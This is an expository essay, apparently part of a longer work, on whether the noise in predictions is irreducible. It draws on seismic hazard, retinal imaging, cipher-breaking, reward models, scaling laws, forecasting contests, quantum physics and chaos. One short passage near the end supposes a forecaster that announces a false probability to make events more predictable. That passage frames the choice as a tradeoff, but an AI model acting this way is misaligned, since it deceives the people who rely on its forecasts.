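| Mean | 1% | 1% |
| Median (50th percentile) | 1% | 0.005% |
| 95th percentile | 1% | 4.6% |

After switching models, an engineer who uses the median curve would think the site about 190 times safer, and one who uses the 95th percentile would think it nearly five times more dangerous, though neither would have learned anything new. The panel concluded that decisions based on percentile curves, unlike those based on the mean, depend on an essentially arbitrary modelling choice.

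Anderson and Brune objected that the classification need not be arbitrary. They proposed an absolute standard that counts only variation over time at a given site as aleatory. Path and site effects repeat, so under this standard uncertainty about them is always epistemic. The standard clarifies which question a hazard analysis should answer, and their thought experiment shows that the classification can change the result when a site will experience several earthquakes. They agree that it makes no difference for a site unlikely to see even one large earthquake in its lifetime. But the standard doesn't show that the remaining variation is irreducible, since a better understanding of how faults break might make some of it predictable.

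The National Academies panel made an exception to its rule for projects where the mean hazard is likely to change during the project's life. Engineers should then take the possible changes into account, because strengthening a finished building is expensive if the estimated hazard rises above a legal limit, while a fall in the estimate brings only a modest gain.

Suppose the legal limit for the site in the table is a 1% chance of exceedance per earthquake, and that new instruments will soon reveal the site's local terms exactly. The estimate will then probably fall, but it has a 12% chance of rising above the limit. If extra strength costs $1 million during construction and $20 million afterwards, waiting costs $2.4 million on average, so building stronger now is cheaper on average. If all the uncertainty were noise, the estimate would never change, and the engineers would not have this reason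 to pay for extra strength. Under this exception, uncertainty that the engineers expect to resolve justifies more caution than the same amount of permanent noise.

The panel thought calculating such future changes would be too complicated even for critical facilities. It suggested instead showing decision-makers how much individual experts' mean estimates differ, but admitted that new evidence might not prove any expert right. Non-ergodic models may offer a better guide, because their uncertainty about the local terms indicates how far new recordings could move the estimate.

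## Cases from machine learning and forecasting

The earthquake models gained more recordings and new terms for location at the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to their improvement. Comparisons in some other fields are cleaner because the thing to predict stays the same and only the predictor or its input changes. In some of these comparisons, a stronger agent found structure in what a weaker one treated as noise. In others, very different predictors all stop at about the same accuracy, which may or may not be the limit set by irreducible noise.

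### A patient's sex in a photograph of the retina

Eye doctors photograph the back of the eye to look for disease. Until 2018 they knew of no way to tell from such a photograph whether the patient was a man or a woman. They had seen many photographs of patients whose sex they knew, so they probably didn't lack examples. For a specialist with only the image, the patient's sex had about one bit of entropy, like a coin toss.

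That year, Ryan Poplin and co-workers at Google reported a neural network that could tell men's eyes from women's in photographs with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.97. The AUC is the chance that the network ranks a random man's photograph as more likely to be male than a random woman's, so guessing scores 0.5. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra et al., 2020) noted that nobody had yet replicated the result. Two groups soon confirmed that networks could do this, though less accurately. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos et al., 2021) used a tool that trains networks without programming. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann et al., 2021) studied a more varied group of patients and also used OCT scans, which image the retina in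 depth.

| Input | Predictor | People | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Neural network (Poplin and co-workers) | A British health study and a screening programme | 0.97 |
| Photographs | Neural network (Korot and colleagues) | The same British study | 0.93 |
| Photographs | Neural network (Munk and colleagues) | Varied eye patients | 0.80 |
| OCT cross-sections | Neural network (Munk and colleagues) | Varied eye patients | 0.84 |
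| Full OCT volumes | Neural network (Munk and colleagues) | Varied eye patients | 0.90 |
| Features measured in photographs | Logistic regression | Young adults | 0.78 |

In the first three rows, the input is the kind of photograph specialists already had, so the gain over the specialists came from the predictor and its training. In the three rows from Munk and colleagues, richer input raised the AUC from 0.80 to 0.90 and cut the average error in predicting a patient's age from 6.3 years to 4.5.

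A predictor's accuracy puts an upper limit on the remaining noise. If it is right about a yes-or-no outcome 86.5% of the time, anyone who sees its answers is left with at most 0.57 bits of uncertainty, the entropy of a coin that lands heads 86.5% of the time. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports that accuracy for Korot and colleagues' network on the British data. On photographs from elsewhere, accuracy fell to 78.6%, which raises the limit to 0.75 bits. Some of what the network had learned was apparently specific to its training data, so a reduction in noise in one setting may not carry over to another.

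The last row comes from *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, which describes a regression on features that doctors can measure, such as the colour of the retina and the shape of the optic disc. A very simple model could therefore capture part of the structure. The specialists had not known which features to combine.

### Ciphers that nobody had read

In 1809, one of Napoleon's generals received a military briefing written in about two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters. Nobody published a full reading of it for 217 years. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) describes how Carter Church, an engineer at a security company, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra one blurry scan of the briefing from a 1969 army journal. The model transcribed the marks and broke the code in about six hours.

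Many other old ciphers were broken in the same weeks. In The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, says that people using AI have cracked most of the list since mid-September. Begeek's *Enigma : l’IA fait tomber deux messages historiques* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic helped to break two German Enigma messages that had gone unsolved for years, leaving seven unbroken.

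The encrypted texts had not changed, so the gain came from the readers, partly through greater effort. Church told AFP that traditional methods work but take so much labour that historians leave many ciphers alone, and that AI mostly adds persistence. The Napoleonic letter might have taken a person weeks. Such a cipher looks like noise only to someone who can't spare that time, but this is still a limit on computation in the argument's sense.

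More computation can't solve every cipher. Tomokiyo expects some to stay unread for years because there is too little relevant data. Very short messages can also be ambiguous. A cipher that replaces each letter with another has about 2⁸⁸ possible keys. The predictability of English provides roughly 3.2 bits per letter for ruling out keys, so a message needs about 88/3.2, or 28, letters before only one readable solution is likely. With fewer letters, several solutions may make sense, and even unlimited computation can't identify the one the writer meant. This may be why claims about short ciphers are hard to settle. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, passed on a report that Anthropic's model had solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes, and one of the first readers to comment linked to a refutation.

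### When annotators disagree

To train chatbots on human preferences, developers show annotators two answers and ask which is better. A reward model then learns to predict the choice from the text of the answers. If annotators split evenly over a pair, collecting more votes from the same pool won't make the next one easier to predict, so the split looks like noise.

In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell trace some of this apparent noise to "hidden context", information that affects the annotators' judgements but that the model doesn't receive. Suppose half the annotators judge answers by how helpful they are and half by how safe. Given a risky question, 90% of the first group prefer a detailed answer to a refusal, but only 10% of the second group do. A model that sees only the answers can't predict a vote with more than 50% accuracy, which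 leaves one bit of entropy. If it also knows which criterion each annotator used, 0.47 bits remain, even though the answers and votes are the same.

The paper's method is for developers who don't have the missing information. The model learns a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide distribution is a sign of hidden context, and the developer can prefer answers that avoid very low scores to those with the highest average. This makes the system more cautious where people appear to disagree. If the developer later adds the annotators' instructions as an input, the distributions should narrow, and this source of caution will weaken. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open when the learned distribution is accurate.

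### The "irreducible loss" of language models

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Its loss is the log loss described earlier, averaged over a large body of text. The loss falls smoothly as models and their training data grow, and researchers often describe it with a formula called a scaling law:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A, B, α, β and E are constants that researchers fit to the measured losses. As N and D grow without limit, the last two terms vanish and only E remains, so researchers call E the irreducible loss. In theory it is the entropy of the next token given the preceding text.

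Researchers can't measure E directly, so they infer it from how fast the improvements shrink as models grow. Suppose three models, each ten times as large as the last, have losses of 0.75, 0.55 and 0.45, and that training data is not a constraint. The first step gained 0.20 and the second 0.10. If each further step gains half as much as the one before, the remaining gains are 0.05, 0.025 and so on, which add up to 0.10, so E is 0.35. If the third loss were 0.46 instead, the same calculation would give 0.386, so an error of 0.01 in one measurement changes the estimate by more than three times as much.

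Some early scaling laws had no constant term, and so implicitly assumed that none of the loss was irreducible. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that leaving the constant out can more than halve the fitted exponents. In 2022, Hoffmann and co-authors at DeepMind included the constant, E, and estimated it at 1.69 nats per token.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, whose work on ensembles appears in an earlier section, made a more recent estimate. They tested models from five families on web pages collected in August 2026, so that the models were less likely to have seen the text in training. They then fitted a single value of E to all the families, while allowing each family its own rate of improvement. The best fit was 0.317 nats per byte, with a plausible range of 0.260 to 0.334.

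In one model family they measured, the loss on the same text fell from 0.665 to 0.446 nats per byte as the models grew from 447 million to 9.7 billion parameters and received more training data. A third of the apparent noise for the smallest model was therefore structure that the largest had learned. The best estimate of E implies that 71% of the remaining loss is noise, but the plausible range is 58% to 75%.

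### What the constant depends on

The estimates from 2022 and 2026 use different units, and the choice of unit can change E for the same text. If a tokeniser (the program that divides text into tokens) produces tokens that average four bytes, a floor of 0.3 nats per byte equals 1.2 nats per token. If the tokens average three bytes, the same floor equals 0.9 nats per token. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use bytes to compare models with different tokenisers.

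Context length matters more for the argument because it changes what the predictor observes. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) points out that the entropy of the next token given the previous n tokens can't rise as n increases. When predicting the murderer's name in a detective story, a model that sees only the previous few words faces more noise than one that sees all the preceding text. So each context length has its own E, and a model with a longer context can reach a loss below the floor for a shorter one.

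*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses this to divide the floor into a "resolvable" part, which disappears if someone supplies the missing context, and a "subjective" part, which remains whatever the context. Adding parameters and training data reduces neither. If a task requires a loss below the subjective floor, the paper recommends redefining the task so that a machine no longer has to do the subjective part.

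E also depends on the kind of data and what the model has to predict. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) fitted separate floors of 0.607 for text and 0.403 for a task combining text and images. It warns that reading these numbers as entropy assumes that making the models larger would eliminate every error caused by their design. If some of that error remained, it would be included in E, and what looked like noise in the data would partly be model bias.

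The estimated floor can depend as much on the form of the equation as on the data. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to models trained on computer programs. The formula above gave a floor clearly above zero, while a more flexible one called Farseer put it near zero. The paper supports the lower value by noting that almost every long stretch of code in the training set occurs only once, and so has only one continuation there. This is weak evidence, because a record of 100 coin tosses is also almost certainly unique, and the next toss is still unpredictable. Measurements at today's scales may not be enough to settle the disagreement between the two formulas.

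Researchers can know the floor of artificial data in advance because they set the probabilities. Barkeshli and colleagues trained networks on random walks through a graph of about 8,000 points, where each step goes to a neighbouring point chosen at random. At a point with 13 neighbours, about the average, the next step has log₂ 13, or 3.7 bits, of uncertainty. Nobody set the probabilities of ordinary text, so researchers have to estimate its floor by extrapolation.

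### Predicting how lives turn out

The Fragile Families Challenge tested many predictors on the same data, which follow more than 4,000 American families for 15 years from the birth of a child (*The Unpredictability of Life*, Nautilus, 2024). 160 teams received nearly 13,000 variables covering the years up to age nine and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, material hardship and eviction.

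The teams' best models explained only about 20% of the variance in grades and hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple regression on four variables. The errors depended much more on the family than on the method, so the teams mostly failed on the same families.

In *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) interviewed 40 of the families to find out why life outcomes are hard to predict, speaking to the young person and the main caregiver separately. They also divided prediction error mathematically into irreducible error and "learning error". Lundberg told Nautilus that a parent's death during the child's teenage years is an example of irreducible error, since no method can foresee it from a factor such as income. Learning error arises when an algorithm fails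 to find a pattern that the data could support.

Both kinds could explain the poor results. The deaths, moves and friendships that followed the ninth birthday were missing from the inputs, and better algorithms couldn't have supplied them. But the teams also had known outcomes for only about 2,000 families, and several times as many variables. With two million families, they might have found patterns that 2,000 can't reveal. Better methods gained little on this sample, but the challenge varied only the method, so its results don't show how much a larger sample or different questions would have helped.

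Here too, what counts as irreducible depends on the data available to the predictor. A parent's death may be unforeseeable from family income when the child is nine but partly foreseeable from the parent's medical records. Lundberg and colleagues conclude that unpredictability should be expected in tasks like this one, but their conclusion applies to the data that social scientists usually have.

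### A statistical tie between bots and professionals

In forecasting contests, people and machines predict the same events, such as elections and company results. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, which are programs built on language models. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals:

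| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of zero would mean that the bots and the professionals did equally well. On yes-or-no questions, the score is 100 times the logarithm of the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the professionals gave it. A score of −20 therefore means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and −0.26 means about 0.3% less.

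Both teams answer the same questions within a season, so the change since 2025 probably reflects better bots. The professionals could already see structure in some of what the earlier bots treated as uncertain. More information may also have helped. The maker of the bot that won in spring 2026 told Metaculus that the bot searches several news and web services before each forecast, although Metaculus doesn't present this as the reason it won.

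The summer gap is not statistically significant. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about 93% of the time. This does not show that the teams are equal, as Metaculus warned after the spring contest, when the gap was also not significant. With 99 questions, the true spring score could plausibly have been anywhere from −4.87 to 2.37.

Other contests have had similar results. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. By November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions.

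*The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench, reports that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the market price on questions taken from prediction markets, and none demonstrably beat it. Forecasters see the current price on these questions and could copy it. These results seem consistent with the idea that both humans and machines have reached the limit of what anyone can predict, but they don't establish it.

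### From a plateau to a floor

A contest measures only a predictor's total loss, which is the entropy plus the predictor's own error. A success therefore sets an upper limit on the noise, as the retinal networks did, but failures don't set a lower limit. If every predictor has the same weakness, their losses will all level off at the same point above the entropy. A thousand additive models of the hallway light would each have a loss of one bit, although the light isn't random.

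A plateau in a scaling law can mislead in the same way. In Hoffmann and co-authors' fit, limited data adds about 0.25 nats per token to the loss at 300 billion training tokens. A developer who kept that dataset and only enlarged the model would see the loss level off at 1.94, and might mistake this for the lowest achievable loss. The fit predicts that more data would bring it down towards 1.69.

A tie can even be evidence against a floor, if the tied forecasters disagree. Let p and q be their probabilities for an event, and let y be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The squared error of their average forecast is

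(y − (p + q)/2)² = ½(y − p)² + ½(y − q)² − ¼(p − q)²

The first two terms on the right are the average of their separate errors. The last term is never positive, so if two forecasters have the same average error but give different probabilities, combining their forecasts gives a lower average error than either has alone. With forecasts of 60% and 80%, the gain is 0.01. Either at least one of them has used its information badly, or each knows something the other doesn't. In both cases, an agent with access to both forecasts faces less noise than either forecaster.

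Averaging helps in the same way under the logarithmic score that Metaculus uses. In spring 2026, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. The two teams clearly gave different forecasts, so their near-tie was not a sign that both had reached the floor.

Agreement among forecasters doesn't prove that the remaining error is irreducible, because forecasters can share errors just as the members of an ensemble can. The teams in the Fragile Families Challenge failed on the same families, which could mean that those lives were unpredictable or that every method missed the same pattern because the sample was too small. A market price that no outsider beats may reflect everything the public knows, but a company's accountant could still beat it on a question about the company's results.

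Good calibration doesn't show that a predictor's remaining uncertainty is irreducible either. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of a predictor that ignores the preceding text and always gives each word a probability equal to its overall frequency. Its probabilities match the observed frequencies perfectly, yet it misses nearly everything that makes language predictable.

Repeating the same case gives stronger evidence for a floor, at least for an agent limited to the inputs that the repetitions share. Two doctors can label one X-ray, and a laboratory can run an experiment many times from the same starting conditions. Such repetition is hardly possible for lives and elections. No two families in the challenge gave the same answers to thousands of questions, and each election happens only once. Weather forecasters have a partial substitute, since they can simulate the atmosphere many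 times from slightly different starting points.

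## Whether any noise is irreducible for every agent

Even when an agent has reached the limit of its own inputs, another agent with better inputs might predict more accurately. So the claim that all noise is relative to the predictor could mean that the amount of noise depends on the agent, as it does for the ferry and the hallway light. It could also mean that for every kind of event, some possible agent would face no noise at all.

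The second claim is much stronger. To state it exactly, define a floor for each kind of event Y:

floor(Y, t) = the lowest average log loss on such events for any physically possible agent that must commit by time t

The strong claim is that this floor is always zero. The time t matters because once a coin has landed, an agent can look at it.

### Four views of chance

Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in 1814 that "nothing would be uncertain" for an all-knowing intellect, now called Laplace's demon. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, reply that exact knowledge of the present might allow exact predictions, but in a chaotic system approximate knowledge soon stops giving even approximate ones. They dispute only the step from determinism to predictability. Determinism is also open to doubt, even in Newton's physics. Eagle (2005), in *Randomness is Unpredictability*,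 recounts the philosopher John Earman's argument that Newton's laws set no limit on speed, and so allow a particle to arrive from infinitely far away with no trace of it in the earlier state of the universe.

The statistician Bruno de Finetti held that probabilities are degrees of belief and not properties of things. *It's all in your head* (Fowlie, 2026) quotes his claim that "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST". Radioactive atoms seem to be a counterexample, since physicists agree on how likely an atom is to decay within an hour and none of them can predict the decay more accurately. De Finetti could explain the agreement, because he proved that anyone who knows the long-run frequency of an outcome and regards the trials as interchangeable must use that frequency as the probability for the next trial. But his proof doesn't explain why no physicist can make a more accurate prediction.

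De Finetti listed several possible reasons for uncertainty: unknown laws, the absence of any law, calculations that nobody can perform and data that nobody can obtain. He thought the reason made no difference to a forecaster. It does matter to the argument about capability, because a more capable agent can overcome some of these obstacles but can't discover a law that doesn't exist.

Supporters of objective chance believe that some probabilities are physical facts. If an atom has a 50% objective chance of decaying within the next hour, the lowest possible expected log loss is one bit for every agent that must predict now. Critics can reply that the evidence for chance consists of stable frequencies and failed predictions, which a hidden deterministic mechanism might also produce. Eagle's *Chance versus Randomness*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, examines the common idea that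 something is random exactly when it happens by objective chance, and notes that scientists also use the idea of randomness where chance may play no part. Biologists treat mutations as random with respect to the genes they alter, even if the chemistry behind them is deterministic.

Eagle proposes instead that randomness is unpredictability for a given predictor. An event E is random for a predictor with a certain theory if the current evidence doesn't change its probability:

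p(E | theory, current evidence) = p(E | theory)

A coin that lands heads 90% of the time can be random in this sense. Eagle also describes an experiment in which a woman claims she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. The order of the cups must be random for her, but the experimenters know it. Almost everything is random for a fungus, while perhaps nothing is for a being like Laplace's intellect.

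The main worry about this definition is that it makes randomness subjective. Eagle replies that what an agent can predict is a matter of fact once its means are fixed, which matches the earlier point about "irreducible". A chess example from the philosopher Timothy Williamson is harder to answer. A weak player can't anticipate a much stronger opponent's moves, but the moves don't seem random. Part of Eagle's answer is that the relevant predictor is a community that includes the stronger player. That may suit science, but it doesn't suit an agent that has to bet alone. The weak player can't consult the opponent before the next move, so the moves are noise for the weak player's bets.

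Eagle's definition makes randomness relative to the predictor, but it doesn't imply that a good enough predictor could eliminate all noise. Some events may be random only for the fungus, while others may be random for every predictor that physics allows.

### What Bell's theorem rules out

The best candidate for a floor above zero is quantum measurement. In a typical test, a source sends pairs of particles to two distant stations. Each station measures its particle using one of two settings and gets +1 or −1. Suppose that each particle carries a fixed answer for each setting, a₀ or a₁ at the first station and b₀ or b₁ at the second. Then for every pair,

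a₀b₀ − a₀b₁ + a₁b₀ + a₁b₁ = a₀(b₀ − b₁) + a₁(b₀ + b₁)

One bracket on the right is always zero and the other is +2 or −2, so the average over many pairs can't exceed 2. Quantum mechanics predicts values up to 2√2, about 2.83, and experiments have found values above 2.

John Bell's theorem rules out fixed answers of this kind, given two assumptions. One is that the setting at one station doesn't affect the result at the other. The other is that the settings are statistically independent of the particles' hidden properties, which *Superdeterminism Without Conspiracy* (Palmer, 2023) calls measurement independence. A theory can still be deterministic if it gives up either assumption.

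The same algebra also limits predictors. Suppose that, before anyone chooses the settings, an agent writes down one prediction for each setting at each station. These four predictions are subject to the same limit of 2 as fixed answers. If a fraction e of the predictions are wrong on average, each of the four products differs from its predicted value in at most 2e of cases, and by 2 each time. The measured average then can't exceed 2 + 16e, so a value of 2.83 requires e to be at least 0.052. The agent must be wrong at least 5% of the time, however much it knows about the particles, as long as the choice of settings is independent of its predictions. Quantum mechanics implies a much higher minimum error rate, because each result on its own is as unpredictable as a fair coin toss.

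Some interpretations of quantum mechanics are deterministic, but they don't help an agent inside the world to predict its own results:

- In David Bohm's pilot-wave theory, exact particle positions determine every result, and distant settings can affect them. Under the theory's usual assumption about how the particles start out, no agent can learn those positions more precisely than the quantum probabilities allow. If it could, it could send signals faster than light.
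- In the many-worlds interpretation, every possible result occurs in some branch of the universe. An agent could know the entire quantum state and still not know which result it would find itself seeing.
- Palmer defends superdeterminism, a minority view that gives up measurement independence. In Palmer's model, the hidden variables behind a result include such things as electrons at the edge of the visible universe. A computer that tried to calculate the result would also have to allow for the effects of its own electrons.

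This noise floor is only as certain as quantum mechanics, which a future theory might replace, but it doesn't depend on anyone's lack of data or computing power.

### A distant electron and a billiard ball

Quantum noise would matter little in daily life if it stayed at the scale of atoms, but chaos can enlarge it. Palmer repeats a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry, which shows how fast errors grow among air molecules. Treat the molecules as hard balls of radius R that travel a distance l between collisions. If a molecule's direction is off by a small angle θ, the molecule arrives at its next collision displaced by about lθ. It then bounces off at an angle that is wrong by about lθ/R. Each collision thus multiplies the error by l/R, and after M collisions

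error ≈ (l/R)^M × first error

An air molecule travels about 10⁻⁷ metres between collisions (l) and has a radius (R) of about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, so an error in its direction grows about a thousandfold per collision. Palmer estimates that the gravity of a butterfly flapping its wings in the Andromeda galaxy changes a molecule's direction by about 10⁻⁹⁰ radians. After 30 collisions, the direction is completely uncertain. The gravity of a single electron at the edge of the visible universe has the same effect after about 50 collisions, which take less than a ten-millionth of a second in air.

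Retellings give slightly different figures. Hammett puts the number at about 60, and Callahan (2007), in *the billiard ball example*, quotes a popular version by Nassim Nicholas Taleb in which the electron affects the fifty-sixth impact of a billiard ball. *Indeterminism and classical mechanics* (2026) credits the example to Berry, with reference to Boris Chirikov, and points out that although no system within the universe is fully isolated, the universe as a whole still is. An intellect that knew the electron's exact position could therefore include it in the calculation.

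Quantum uncertainty closes this loophole for physical agents after far fewer collisions. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, calculated how many collisions it takes before quantum mechanics leaves open which ball takes part in the next one. For billiard balls a metre apart, the smallest possible uncertainty in where two balls meet is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres. Each collision multiplies it by about 70, so after eight it is as large as a ball's radius. For bumper cars, it takes 25 collisions. For molecules in air and water, the uncertainty is about as large as a molecule's radius from the start. These are estimates for idealised balls, but they suggest that the example doesn't need a source of noise as exotic as the distant electron.

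### Is there a two-week limit on weather forecasts?

If errors in a weather forecast double every day, each halving of the initial error extends the forecast by one day, much as each extra bit of precision extended predictions of the Lorenz system. Heninger and Johnson call these logarithmic returns, but a small enough initial error would still allow a forecast for any given day.

In 1969, Edward Lorenz proposed a stricter limit on forecasting, one that better measurements could not overcome. Small disturbances in the air grow faster than large ones, so an error confined to very small scales quickly spreads to larger ones. Suppose that halving the scale of the smallest error adds seven days to a forecast, the next halving adds 3.5 days, the next 1.75, and so on. The total gain never exceeds 14 days, however precise the measurements. If errors instead doubled at a steady rate, a longer forecast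 would only require more precise measurements.

In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) trace the familiar two-week limit on weather prediction to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and co-authors, who found that errors in an early model doubled every five days. Later simulations with more detailed physics gave a limit of about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

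Vonich and Hakim then tested the limit with GraphCast, a neural network that forecasts the weather. They ran a forecast, compared it with what had happened, and repeatedly adjusted the starting state to reduce the error. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the error at ten days by 86% on average. In 61 cases run with more precise arithmetic, the forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days. They conclude that large-scale weather may be predictable for much longer than two weeks.

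There is also evidence against this conclusion. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to another neural network, Pangu-Weather, the largest reduction in its error was 21%, on day four, when GraphCast's error fell by 62%. Some of the adjustments had evidently compensated for GraphCast's faults. Vonich and Hakim also cite a 2023 experiment by Selz and Craig, in which Pangu-Weather didn't show the rapid growth of small errors that Lorenz's argument relies on. On the conventional view, such a network leaves out the process that limits real forecasts. Vonich and Hakim suggest instead that small-scale errors may have little effect on large weather patterns.

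In a later study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself. The forecasts improved by a similar amount, so a better forecast doesn't show that the starting state has become more accurate. They then accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. This narrowed the gap between the two models' improvements from 64% to 10%, which suggests that more of the remaining changes corrected real errors in the starting state.

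These experiments make the two-week limit look less established. They don't show that any agent can forecast the weather a month ahead, because Vonich and Hakim needed data on the later weather to find the right starting state. They leave open whether forecasters could find such states in time.

Forecasts would probably still have some horizon even if Lorenz's argument failed. Suppose that errors double daily and that the smallest error quantum physics allows is 10⁻¹⁵ of the size that ruins a forecast. The forecast then fails after about 50 days, since 2⁵⁰ is about 10¹⁵. Agents can still predict averages beyond such a horizon, and Hammett notes that no number of butterflies can make it snow in New York in July.

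### Matching pennies

The next source of noise is deliberate. In the game of matching pennies, Ann and Bob each place a coin heads or tails up and reveal them together. Ann wins if the coins match and Bob wins if they don't. Suppose Bob decides by privately tossing a fair coin. If Ann plays heads with probability q, her chance of winning is

½ × q + ½ × (1 − q) = ½

The q cancels, so Ann's strategy makes no difference. Even with unlimited computing power, she would win half the time, because Bob's choice leaves her with one bit of uncertainty. If Bob chose heads 60% of the time, Ann could win 60% of games by always playing heads.

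This guarantee requires that Ann can't see or predict Bob's toss. Eagle observes that a player only needs a process that opponents can't predict. A pseudorandom generator is enough against a weak opponent, but if Bob doesn't know his opponent's ability, he would be safer with a quantum device in a sealed box. Nobody can predict the device's result before it is produced. Afterwards, Bob knows the result and Ann could learn it from a hidden camera, so her uncertainty depends on her acquisition class.

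A secret random key can protect a message in the same way. Suppose switch B in the hallway is one bit of a message, switch A is one bit of a random key, and the light is the encrypted bit. An eavesdropper who sees only the light learns nothing about B, however much computing power they have. For a longer message, this works only if the key is as long as the message and the sender never reuses it. The old ciphers in the previous section mostly had much shorter keys, which is why longer messages gave codebreakers information they could use to decipher them.

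### Predicting agents that react

A driver could hear a forecast of whether she will turn left or right and then always do the opposite. Every forecast she heard would be wrong, even though her behaviour isn't random. An observer who kept quiet could predict her every time. Her behaviour therefore limits what an agent can correctly announce to her, but not what it can know.

Suppose two agents of equal ability try to predict each other by simulation. To simulate the second agent, the first must also simulate the second's simulation of the first, and so on, so neither can finish in time. A much more powerful agent might be able to simulate a weaker one completely. The limit therefore depends on the difference in ability, and growing capability doesn't remove it if all agents improve together.

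A forecaster can sometimes account for the effect of its own forecast. Suppose that announcing a probability p of a traffic jam persuades some drivers to stay at home, so the actual chance of a jam becomes 0.9 − 0.6p. An announcement of 56.25% is correct, since 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.5625 = 0.5625. The forecaster has accounted for the reaction perfectly but still faces 0.99 bits of uncertainty about the jam. It could reduce this to 0.88 bits by falsely announcing 100%, which would lower the chance of a jam to 30%. An agent that influences events may therefore have to choose between forecasting honestly and making events more predictable.

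People may also be hard to predict for physical reasons. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, but it is unknown whether the whole brain amplifies atomic uncertainty into differences in behaviour. In a LessWrong discussion of their essay, *superintelligence is not omniscience*, one commenter replied that a capable system asked to solve a problem would choose plans that don't rely on predicting the unpredictable. Such an agent would be less uncertain about whether it would succeed, but just as uncertain about the events its plans avoided relying on.

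### Impossible or too costly

A noise floor above zero means that no agent can predict perfectly. Much of the noise people call irreducible is merely too expensive to predict. It may be feasible to film a die and calculate how it will land, but it isn't worth spending $1,000 on equipment to win a single $10 bet. What is too expensive changes as costs fall, as the deciphering of Napoleonic letters shows. Cheaper computing doesn't change limits set by physics.

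| Source of uncertainty | Could any possible agent remove it in advance? | Everyday examples |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum measurement | No, according to current physics | Radioactive decay, hardware random-number generators |
| Chaos over short periods | Largely, at a cost that rises steeply with the length of the forecast | Next week's weather, most billiard shots |
| Chaos over long periods | No, once quantum uncertainty has grown large enough | The weather on a given day next year, probably lottery draws |
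| Private random choices | Not before the choice if the source is quantum; afterwards, only with access to the secret | Passwords, surprise inspections, bluffs in poker |
| Agents that react to forecasts | Often, if the forecast stays secret and the forecaster is much more capable | Markets, traffic, negotiations |

Chaotic noise can quickly become impractical to remove. If errors double daily, extending a forecast by 30 days requires measuring the starting state about a billion times as accurately. No foreseeable agent could measure the atmosphere that well, even if physics allows it.

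Researchers disagree about how much everyday uncertainty is irreducible for every agent. Albrecht and Phillips argue that every successful practical use of probability to describe physical randomness ultimately depends on quantum noise. They trace the randomness of a coin toss to the nervous system. They estimate that molecules jostling in the fluid around nerve cells make the timing of a hand movement uncertain by about a millisecond, which changes the coin's rotation by about half a turn. They call this a plausibility argument because their model leaves out many details.

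The physicist Sean Carroll suggested bets on the millionth digit of π as a counterexample, since the digit involves no quantum noise. Albrecht and Phillips reply that such a bet is fair only because whoever picks the digit does so without regard to its value, and that this independence comes from quantum noise in the brain or in a device such as a roulette wheel. This may explain why the bet is fair, but a bettor who can calculate the digit has no uncertainty about it.

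Even if Albrecht and Phillips are right about where randomness comes from, most everyday uncertainty could still be reducible, because the minimum possible uncertainty can fall long before an agent has to decide. A camera can film a coin after random variation in the tosser's nerves has already affected the toss. A patient's sex may likewise depend on molecular chance at conception, but decades later a neural network can usually identify it from a photograph of the retina.

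## How the amount of noise sets an agent's caution

An agent that learns to predict part of what it treated as noise doesn't automatically become bolder. That depends on its decision rule, the formula that turns its forecasts into stakes, margins or actions. The calculations below assume that the agent's finer predictions are correct. (The next section deals with errors in them.)

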